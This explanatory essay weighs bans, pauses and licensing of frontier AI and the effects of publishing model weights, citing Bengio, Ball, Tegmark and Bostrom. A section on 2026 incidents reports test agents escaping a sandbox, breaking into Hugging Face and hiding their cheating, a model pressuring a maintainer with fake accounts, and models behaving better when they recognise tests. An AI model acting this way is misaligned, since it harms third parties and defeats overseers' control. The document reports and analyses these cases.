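# Whether Powerful AI Should Be Banned, and What Publishing It Changes

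## What would a ban forbid, and what does it mean to publish an AI model?

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build them at great expense, and people use them to write software, answer questions, do research and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Since about 2023, a growing number of scientists, campaigners and politicians have argued that nobody should build AI beyond a certain level of power. In the same period, some developers have put models nearly as strong as the best on the internet, where anyone can download them for free. The arguments about banning and publishing models depend on a few technical facts about what a model consists of.

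### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of many simple calculating units arranged in layers and connected to one another. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the strengths of the connections they came along, adds up the results and passes on a new number. Those connection strengths are the model's weights. They start out as random numbers, so the network at first produces gibberish. During training, a program feeds the network a piece of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of words of this, the weights hold what the model has learned about subjects such as grammar, chemistry and programming, without anyone having written those abilities in by hand. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in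 January 2025, has 671 billion weights, and its files take up roughly 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

A developer needs training code, data and chips to build an AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the process into stages. Developers first collect huge amounts of text, images and other material, then clean it by filtering out duplicates and some of the harmful content. In pre-training, they run this material through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they make the model usable by rewarding the answers they want and penalising the ones they don't, and they also train it to refuse dangerous requests. Finally, they build a product around the model, with a chat window, web access and perhaps a filter that blocks harmful questions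 and answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A stranger who had only the training code, which sets out the network's design and runs the corrections, could study the developer's methods and train a small model, but could not produce a frontier model without the data and the chips. The data would reveal what the model learned from and help a rival who already had everything else. The chips can train or run any model for which the owner has the other parts. But anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program for running them has the working model, without having to collect the data or pay for the training. Running a model still takes hardware, though far less than training does. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some published models need specialised machines while others are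 small enough for a personal device.

Talk of "publishing the code" of an AI model is a little misleading. With ordinary software, the source code is nearly all a competent programmer needs, and they can turn the published code of a web browser into a working browser in an afternoon. Someone with an AI model's training code but not its weights would still have to train the model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most developers who "open" a model today publish the weights and keep the training code and data to themselves.

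### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Developers share their models to very different degrees. Google let no outsider use its Flamingo model. People can reach the image generator Midjourney only through its own application, while outside programmers can build Anthropic's Claude 4 into their products by sending it requests over the internet. OpenAI offers similar access to GPT-5 and also lets customers adjust the model for their own needs, though on OpenAI's terms. All of these models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and can watch how people use the model, repair it for everyone at once, or withdraw it.

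An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 are examples. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer needs no account with the developer, and the developer does not see what they do with it.

Open source is a stricter standard than open weights. A fully open-source model comes with its weights, training data and training code, under terms that let anyone use, change and share them. Meta's Llama models don't meet this standard, because Meta supplies the code for running them but not for training them, and its licence restricts what users may do. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, comes closer, with public weights, data and code but some limits on use. The distinction matters a good deal for science, because researchers who have the data can check what a model learned from. It matters much less for danger,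 because an open-weight release already gives people the weights they need to use the model's abilities.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning changes a finished model by training it further, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples. A hospital could fine-tune a general model on a large collection of radiological images to make it better at reading scans. It would need either the model's weights or a developer willing to offer fine-tuning as a service. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse certain requests, and the developer can't prevent this once the model is published.

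Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek had its R1 model work through problems in writing, then fine-tuned other models, including DeepSeek-V3, on that text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, V3 then had much of R1's ability in mathematics, coding and document analysis. The fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000, not including V3's original pre-training. Other researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

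Distillation needs only a model's answers, so a rival can try it on a closed model by asking enough questions through the ordinary service. Keeping weights private therefore slows the spread of a model's skills but does not stop it. However, distillation cannot by itself push the best models further because it requires an existing model to learn from, so a rule against building stronger models would partly constrain even developers who rely on copying.

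### Building, offering and publishing

A government that wants to restrict powerful AI can forbid people to build it, to offer it to users, or to publish its weights.

A rule on building applies to training. It is the only kind that prevents a company from having the model at all, even for internal use. That matters because outsiders know especially little about the models AI companies run internally.

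A rule on offering applies when a developer wants to open a model to customers. The United States already has something like this. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites reporting by the news site Axios that the National Security Agency's oversight of unreleased models works like "a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A company that fails such a review still has its model, and unless the rule also covers internal use, it can keep using the model, perhaps to help develop the next one.

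A rule on publishing forbids only the release of a model's weights, so a developer can still train the model and sell access to it. The rule could also allow degrees of openness. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wants a tiered system in which developers may open up a model only as far as they have shown that it is safe to do so. CFG's *Beyond the binary* argues that ideology, precedent and commercial pressure are poor reasons for a release. Even a strict rule would cover only deliberate publication. Thieves could also circulate a closed model's weights, although no such theft had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025.

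### Ban, pause, slowdown and licensing

Proposals also differ in how much they stop, and for how long.

| Measure | What it stops | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Building any system of a named kind | Never, or once stated conditions hold |
| Pause | Development above a stated level | Once stated conditions hold or an agreed period runs out, after which work resumes |
| Agreed slowdown | Nothing outright; it limits how fast capabilities grow | When the parties judge that safety work has caught up |
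| Licensing | Building or releasing without official approval | No end date; the authority decides case by case |

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the best-known call for a pause. Its open letter asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but the laboratories did not stop.

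Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a prominent advocate of an agreed slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes "pacing", which he distinguishes from a halt in training. Companies would keep developing models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He sets out three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. In a follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing but asks for a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI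 designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. Amodei has a commercial interest in distinguishing a slowdown from a ban, since a slowdown would leave Anthropic in business at the frontier and a ban might not.

A company can also slow down without any agreement. Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks over safety, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic is slowing AI development* (2026). No rule requires its competitors to wait too, as an agreed slowdown would.

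Licensing is the most familiar arrangement, since governments already license medicines and nuclear power stations. A government that sets up a licensing system expects to approve some applicants. But a licensing office that rejects every applicant is in practice a ban, as is a pause whose conditions nobody can meet.

A ban must also define its target. Most campaigners for a ban want to forbid superintelligence, which generally means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. No one has shown that such a system exists. The word has also recently become ambiguous. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which federal agencies are now instructed to use. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026)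 reported that the order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI". A ban on superintelligence would not cover today's chatbots under the older meaning, but would outlaw the whole field of AI under the order's.

Even people who use the word in the older sense draw the line in different places. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines artificial superintelligence as any AI whose abilities are so far above human ones that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A system could meet that test while being mediocre at plenty of mental work, and one that beat every human at most mental work could still fail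 it. Neither that test nor a comparison with human performance would help an inspector much, because the inspector would have to judge a model before it exists. The draft treaty therefore sets limits on AI development and presumes that anyone who exceeds them without permission from the treaty's own agency is trying to build superintelligence, so the ban works largely through licensing.

### Where the two disputes meet

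As of December 2026, the strongest model the public can use is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to the general index that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses. The best open-weight models are Chinese. They are about three months behind on that index, and Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that they are six to seven months behind in hacking skills. Some laboratories have stronger models than they have released, so public scores understate how capable the best existing models are.

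People disagree about whether anyone should build AI above some level of power. Proponents of a ban see such AI as dangerous, while opponents reply that a ban is unattainable or would mean giving up too much. A separate dispute is about publishing a powerful model by releasing its weights. People disagree about whether this resembles handing out instructions for a weapon, and about how much it adds to the danger.

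A person can hold any combination of views on the two questions, but the answers interact because nobody can recall a published model. If a government orders a company to shut down a closed model, the company can cut off every customer the same day. No company can do that with an open-weight model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the files down, which makes them harder for casual users to find, but people who have already downloaded the weights keep working copies and can post them again elsewhere. A later ban could still forbid training stronger models, and could even make possessing the old ones a crime, but it could not recover every copy. If a legislature puts off the question of publication while it debates a ban, any models published in the meantime will limit what the ban can achieve.

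## Why do some people say powerful AI should not be built at all?

People want to restrict AI for many reasons, including lost jobs, surveillance and the help it could give to terrorists. Most of these are reasons to regulate how people use AI. The case for not building it at all rests mainly on a narrower worry, about AI that could overpower everyone, including the company that made it. The argument has four steps:

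1. AI far more capable than people would be able to defeat human attempts to control it.
2. No known method reliably gives such an AI the aims its developers want it to have.
3. The first serious failure might be irreversible, so developers could not learn from it and try again.
4. Therefore nobody should build such AI until this changes.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* separates this worry from the others in much the same way. The paper is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. They think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars, cyberattacks and police states, but not AI that permanently took power away from people.

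### Joy, Yudkowsky and Soares, and the 2025 statement

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early version of the case in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because the products of all three might be able to copy themselves. One machine could then become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He also expected these technologies to require little besides knowledge, unlike nuclear weapons, which had required rare materials and guarded information, so small groups could cause destruction that had once taken a government.

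Joy considered defences, such as a nanotechnological shield that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed as an immune system for all life on Earth. But he thought nobody could stop such a shield from attacking living things, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". That goes further than a ban on building particular machines, though Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research into AI algorithms.

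Joy's forecasts have a mixed record. He thought the breakthrough needed for molecular machines that could build almost anything was quite likely within 20 years, but it has not happened. His guess that intelligent machines might be possible by 2030 has held up much better.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, applied the argument to AI alone and stated its conclusion with far more certainty. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like today's understanding, would kill everyone. They do not treat this as a risk to weigh against benefits. In an online supplement, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they suggest that people who expect countries to cheat are imagining a 95% chance of riches and a 5% chance of killing everyone, which some reckless leader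 might accept. Yudkowsky and Soares think the real prospect is "global suicide", which nobody who understood it would want.

Someone can reject that near-certainty and still want a ban. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since governments strictly regulate nuclear plants over risks that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

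The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, gathered a broader coalition in October 2025. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, in the usual sense of the word. The prohibition would stay until two conditions held:

- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
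- "strong public buy-in"

The statement has 71,390 signatures, about 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Five Nobel laureates signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Political opposites signed too, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser under President Obama. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement does not ask anyone to stop building ordinary AI now. The institute's own polling found 64% in agreement and 5% in favour of the status quo, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the institute, has said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that figure seems to count everyone who did not choose the status quo.

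### Permanent and conditional bans

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would combine an immediate pause on advanced AI with a "permanent BAN on superintelligence", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders described superintelligence as a mind smarter than any human and able to operate "beyond our control", so even his permanent ban might not cover a system that people could control.

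The signatories of the 2025 statement want a conditional ban. So do Yudkowsky and Soares, despite the title of their book, who write that eighty years of delay "might well be enough". Scher and colleagues would halt development for as long as it takes to make superintelligence safe, potentially decades. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, gives no end date. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a prohibition because no technical solution is "in sight", which leaves open what should happen if one appears.

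The four-step argument alone doesn't justify a permanent ban. If the reason for a ban is that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, that reason disappears once somebody finds out. A supporter of a permanent ban also has to argue that people should not build superintelligence even if they could control it. Tegmark has given reasons for this, including that people would depend on handouts from a government or a technology executive once machines did all the paid work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, raised a political objection in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* in 2024. He wrote that even a controllable superintelligence would need institutions to stop any one person, company or government from abusing it, and that those institutions don't exist. The 2025 statement's requirement of public buy-in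 allows for both concerns, since the public could refuse a system that scientists had declared safe.

### Could AI defeat human control?

Bengio argues that matching the best AI researchers would be enough to make AI dangerous, even if it did not surpass people at everything. A company that had trained one such model could run hundreds of thousands of copies without a break, and those copies could design better models, perhaps moving from human-level to superhuman ability in months. If AI could also run robots well enough to do physical work, it would no longer need people, and an AI that tended to preserve itself would have a reason to stop them from switching it off. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former British defence secretary Des Browne contrasts AI with the nuclear weapons he used to oversee, which cannot improve themselves, copy themselves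 or resist being shut down.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that AI self-improvement would become a runaway process. In a November 2025 debate with Tegmark, published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he observed that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and that none of these loops ran out of control. Tegmark replied that people had been part of all those loops and had set their pace. He compared AI research without people to the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb. Ball is right that self-improvement need not run out of control, but his examples are weak evidence about a process without people. Neither man had evidence about how fast such a process would go.

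The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a deeper objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people can limit how much of it a capable system gets. Engineers already have many ways to do this, such as giving a program access only to what its task requires, installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold, making its actions reversible, and having simpler, more reliable programs monitor less reliable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think people who believe in superintelligence give up on such measures too early and rely entirely on the AI having good intentions.

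Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will leave people far behind. They argue that humans became powerful by using tools and that AI tools will make them more powerful still, so they compare AI with people who use AI. They concede that in chess a human partner now adds almost nothing to the machine, but they think few real tasks resemble chess. They make two testable predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

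AI-assisted humans can keep other AI in check only if the AI helping them does what they want, so the argument depends partly on solving the problem that worries the ban's supporters. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes that control can be enough when an AI's aims are wrong. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with older tools. People can believe AI is abnormal without supporting a ban. The second reply's author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because the West needs AI for its own defence.

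### Can developers give AI the aims they intend?

Alignment is researchers' term for giving AI the intended aims. It is hard partly because nobody can read a trained model's goals from its weights or type in new ones. Miotti reports Amodei's estimate that people understand about 3% of what happens inside these models.

Bengio argues that giving an AI safety instructions may not make it safe. Suppose a developer gives an AI a goal and a list of safety rules written in ordinary language. If the AI can easily reach the goal while respecting every reasonable reading of the rules, the rules work as intended. If it can't, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and a strong search will tend to find readings that follow the wording of the rules but defeat their purpose. Companies' lawyers do this with tax law, and legislators close the loopholes afterwards. Bengio doubts that people would get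 many chances to fix the rules for an AI cleverer than the best legal team.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people would soon stop an AI that took its orders too literally. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and the maker would redesign it. Organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones. An AI might behave well until it had power and then change, and they acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. But they regard deception as an engineering problem, and one that AI can help to detect, since investigators can examine a model's insides.

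Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research may show it. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurement could settle which. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because more measurement won't reveal the answer. They have a point about the kind of uncertainty. But observing the asteroid did not bring it any closer, whereas AI companies are building stronger models while the research on misalignment continues.

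### What happened when AI agents got loose in 2026

Until 2026, people on both sides argued mostly from laboratory demonstrations and thought experiments. Then several AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) entered real organisations' systems during tests.

The best-known case began with an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the models' refusals to do such work, according to the security firm Elcomsoft. Axios reported that more than a thousand agents escaped the test environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged in messages to one another that they were violating their human supervisors' instructions. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), Hugging Face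 recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July. The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in software shipped to users.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion partly with its own AI and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agent was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the agent was its own and the models behind it included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident".

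Anthropic disclosed four cases of its own between late July and early September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the company had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The models broke into real systems, and one of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment.

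In a separate incident in July, the same model, Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had given it internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, and reports that no harm resulted. Its researchers then replayed the scenario and describe the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). When they told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test, it attacked just as often, but when they asked it separately whether such an attack would be harmful, it often answered yes. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. They may have behaved better because they had better aims, or only because they recognised the test.

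These incidents are good evidence that current training does not reliably produce agents that stay within the limits people set. The replays are especially strong evidence because a model that could label the attack as harmful still carried it out, so ignorance alone does not explain the failure. The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI can defeat human control. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, the agents were looking for test answers rather than lasting power, and the testers had removed some of the protections that apply to ordinary customers. People recovered from all of these failures and learned from them, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how developers find and fix bad systems.

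Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give an AI access to anything important only after it has proved itself, but nobody gave the OpenAI agents access to Hugging Face. One of the models involved was still unreleased, so a rule that applied only when a company offered a model to customers would not have covered it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the Hugging Face breach as an early indication of loss of control. In 2025 the institute ran exercises simulating an emergency at an AI laboratory, and found that monitoring lagged well behind what the models could do.

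In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at the two companies no longer think their strongest internal models can be released safely. Those models are reportedly far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain in internal tests. Some of the staff believe the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. They have seen systems that outsiders haven't, so their alarm deserves some weight. But outsiders can't check the tests behind it, and a model that is hard to contain is well short of impossible to contain. Staff have also discussed keeping future models for internal use only, but Anthropic responded that this would not make a model safe.

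### Would there be a second chance?

Societies have usually made technology safer after accidents. People drove cars for decades before governments required seat belts. In the debate with Ball, Tegmark agreed that this approach works for most inventions, including most AI, but argued that it fails when a single mistake could do too much damage. Nobody would let shops sell hydrogen bombs and wait for an explosion before regulating them. He considers superintelligence a greater danger than nuclear war, which he thinks would leave some survivors even at its worst.

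Ball conceded part of this. American law relies heavily on liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, and he agreed that liability fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. He prefers to guard against such disasters at physical bottlenecks, for instance by making DNA synthesis firms check orders for dangerous sequences. That could help against a man-made plague, but it doesn't address an AI that escapes control by some other route.

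Ball's main argument is that the disaster is very unlikely. He put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%, and he suspects that companies would call the government before releasing a model that might overthrow it. Tegmark objected that a company can misjudge its own product, as the makers of thalidomide did. He said the drug had maimed more than 100,000 American babies, but it actually harmed about 10,000 children, nearly all of them outside the United States. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had withheld approval of the drug, which supports Tegmark's case for requiring approval in advance.

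Tegmark estimated a more than 90% chance that people would lose control if superintelligence arrived with no regulation. He based this partly on a study he had worked on, which examined a popular proposal for using AI to supervise stronger AI. By his account, the supervision failed 92% of the time under the most optimistic assumptions. The study covered only one method of control, so it provides little evidence about others.

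Two informed people have given estimates of 0.01% and over 90%, so it is hard to treat either number as a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all such figures lack a foundation. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident because there have been many of them, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but AI takeover has neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. If they are right, a claimed 10% chance of extinction gives little support to a ban, but nobody can establish that the chance is negligible either.

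### From danger to prohibition

The two sides then disagree about who has the burden of proof. Bengio thinks that with so much at stake, people who want to go ahead need very strong evidence that there is nothing to worry about. If AI doubled human lifespans but carried a risk of killing everyone, he would accept a later cure for cancer to allow time to bring AI under control. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want restrictions, because they think a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That principle is attractive when the person taking a risk bears most of it, but it is less persuasive here because, if the ban's supporters are right, a few companies are taking the risk on behalf of everyone else.

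Ball's most practical objection is that lawmakers would have to define what they were banning. He imagined a future model that had solved the open problems of mathematics and was better than any person at law and programming. Many people would call it superintelligent, but he saw nothing inherently dangerous in it. Tegmark replied that the law didn't have to mention superintelligence. It could require companies to show independent experts that a system meets safety standards, as the FDA requires of drug makers, beginning with a good quantitative case that the system won't overthrow the government. Ball pointed out that this is licensing, and that Tegmark had spent little time on the statement he was there to defend. He also feared that a licensing office would start by screening for takeover risk and go on to block useful models because they threatened someone's job.

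Ball objects more to the condition for lifting the ban than to the ban itself. According to Mowshowitz, he told the statement's defenders that he would have kept quiet if they had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". Ball argues that to find out whether superintelligence is safe, researchers must build at least large parts of it and test them in a confined setting. A ban would then allow only one officially approved group, perhaps a cartel of governments, to build the most powerful technology in the world. Ball fears tyranny, so for him the ban might be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. Mowshowitz answers that nobody could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and that the sensible aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before building it.

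Ball has found a real difficulty with a conditional ban. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, experiments on weaker models may never produce the scientific consensus needed to end the ban. But if those experiments are informative enough to produce it, developers can learn a good deal by trial and error, and the case for stopping is less urgent. Supporters of a conditional ban need something in between, such as a theory that can predict how a system will behave before anyone builds it. Engineers have such theories for bridges, but not for neural networks. Ball's alternative also has a difficulty, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a confined setting at the time.

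Narayanan and Kapoor don't think policymakers can find a middle course between preparing for superintelligence and treating AI as a normal technology. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and expose everyone to the flaws of the same few models. Spreading AI widely, including through open models, would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but could release something uncontrollable if it isn't. They advise governments to pursue openness cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice depends on a clear warning coming in time to act on it, and the ban's supporters doubt that one will.

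## What would be lost by not building it?

Even if every country obeyed a ban, people would go without whatever good the forbidden AI would have done. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI and would hurt industry and financial markets. Opponents of a ban think the largest loss would be in medicine, and some think avoiding that loss justifies a substantial risk of extinction.

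### Medicine and the early replies to Joy

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects biomedicine to bring AI's biggest humanitarian benefits. He predicts that AI will greatly increase the number of candidate drugs, make new drugs safer and more effective, and produce treatments for diseases that have never had one. These forecasts come from someone who sells AI. Amodei adds that a candidate drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European approval process, an obstacle that intelligence alone cannot remove. He wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some slower experiments.

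Critics of Bill Joy's call for relinquishment were already making the medical argument in 2000. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because someone might misuse the technology. He thought the benefits and dangers were too entangled to separate. The philosopher Max More made the argument more fiercely in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). Joy feared the extinction of humanity, and More replied that it was already happening one person at a time, through ageing and death. He called this "serial extinction" and considered it unethical to hold back technologies that might end it. More also denied that survival was the highest value, so he might have rejected relinquishment even if it made people safer.

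Both men were answering a proposal to give up whole fields, including much of genetics. A ban on superintelligence would not restrict genetics. Kurzweil supported what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. A supporter of the ban could argue that superintelligence is a similarly specific target.

Kurzweil was optimistic largely because he trusted defences. He pointed out that computer viruses had grown more sophisticated without destroying the internet, because defenders kept up, and he expected even greater efforts against deadlier threats. But he did not think defences would work against hostile AI. In *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2006), he reasoned that a defence has to be more intelligent than the threat, so people could do little against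 a smarter machine bent on destroying them. His best suggestion was to build AI in an open, democratic society and hope it absorbed good values, which he admitted was not foolproof.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues for accepting a good deal of the risk of extinction from AI. This surprised many of his readers, because he had done much to make that risk a serious academic subject. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

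His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

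which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

At that limit, a person would trade 40 years of expected life for a 3% chance of 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that trade, and Bostrom doesn't recommend it. He notes that few people would risk immediate death on a coin flip to double their remaining lifespan, and his later models allow for such caution. The limit also depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years of life. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, it falls to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are then worth very little today.

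### What a year's delay costs

A ban could be temporary, and each extra year would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk enough to outweigh the deaths in the meantime. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.7%. Suppose superintelligence would end those deaths if it worked and kill everyone if it failed, and count only people who are alive now. If safety research during a year's delay cut the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point, it would save 82 million lives on average, more than the 60 million lost by waiting. A cut of half a point would save only 41 million. The delay would therefore save lives overall if research cut the chance by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

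The exact figure is slightly lower, because some of the people who die during the wait would have died in a failed launch anyway. With a 20% risk remaining, it is about 0.6 points. Other assumptions change it much more:

| Assumption | Lives a year's delay costs | Lives lost if everyone dies | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would end all deaths; only living people count | 60 million | 8.2 billion | 0.7 points |
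| AI would prevent half of deaths | 30 million | 8.2 billion | 0.4 points |
| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 6 million | 8.2 billion | 0.07 points |
| AI would end all deaths; ten future people count for each living one | 60 million | 90 billion | 0.07 points |

Slow drug trials reduce the harm from delaying AI less than one might expect. If every cure arrives eight years after the AI that discovers it, postponing the AI by a year still postpones every cure by a year.

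If humanity survives for long, ten future people for each living one is a modest assumption. In 2013, Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives, more than the number of people who die in a year. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* describes and disputes the resulting argument that the harm from delay to people now alive is negligible compared with the loss of all future generations.

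Counting future people lowers the break-even point, but not to zero, because humanity faces other dangers while it waits. If those dangers have a 0.1% chance of wiping everyone out each year, and superintelligence would prevent them, then a year's delay must cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder (2021) weighed these two risks against each other in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

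The calculation also shows why people who disagree about the size of the risk disagree about delay. Dean Ball puts the chance of a deadly AI takeover at about 0.01%, so no research could cut it by 0.7 percentage points. For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, a year's delay is justified if research removes about a fourteenth of that risk. Nobody has measured how quickly research reduces the risk.

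### When Bostrom's model favours waiting

Bostrom's fuller model assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage every year, and finds the launch date that gives living people the most expected years of life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits, among others:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
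|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

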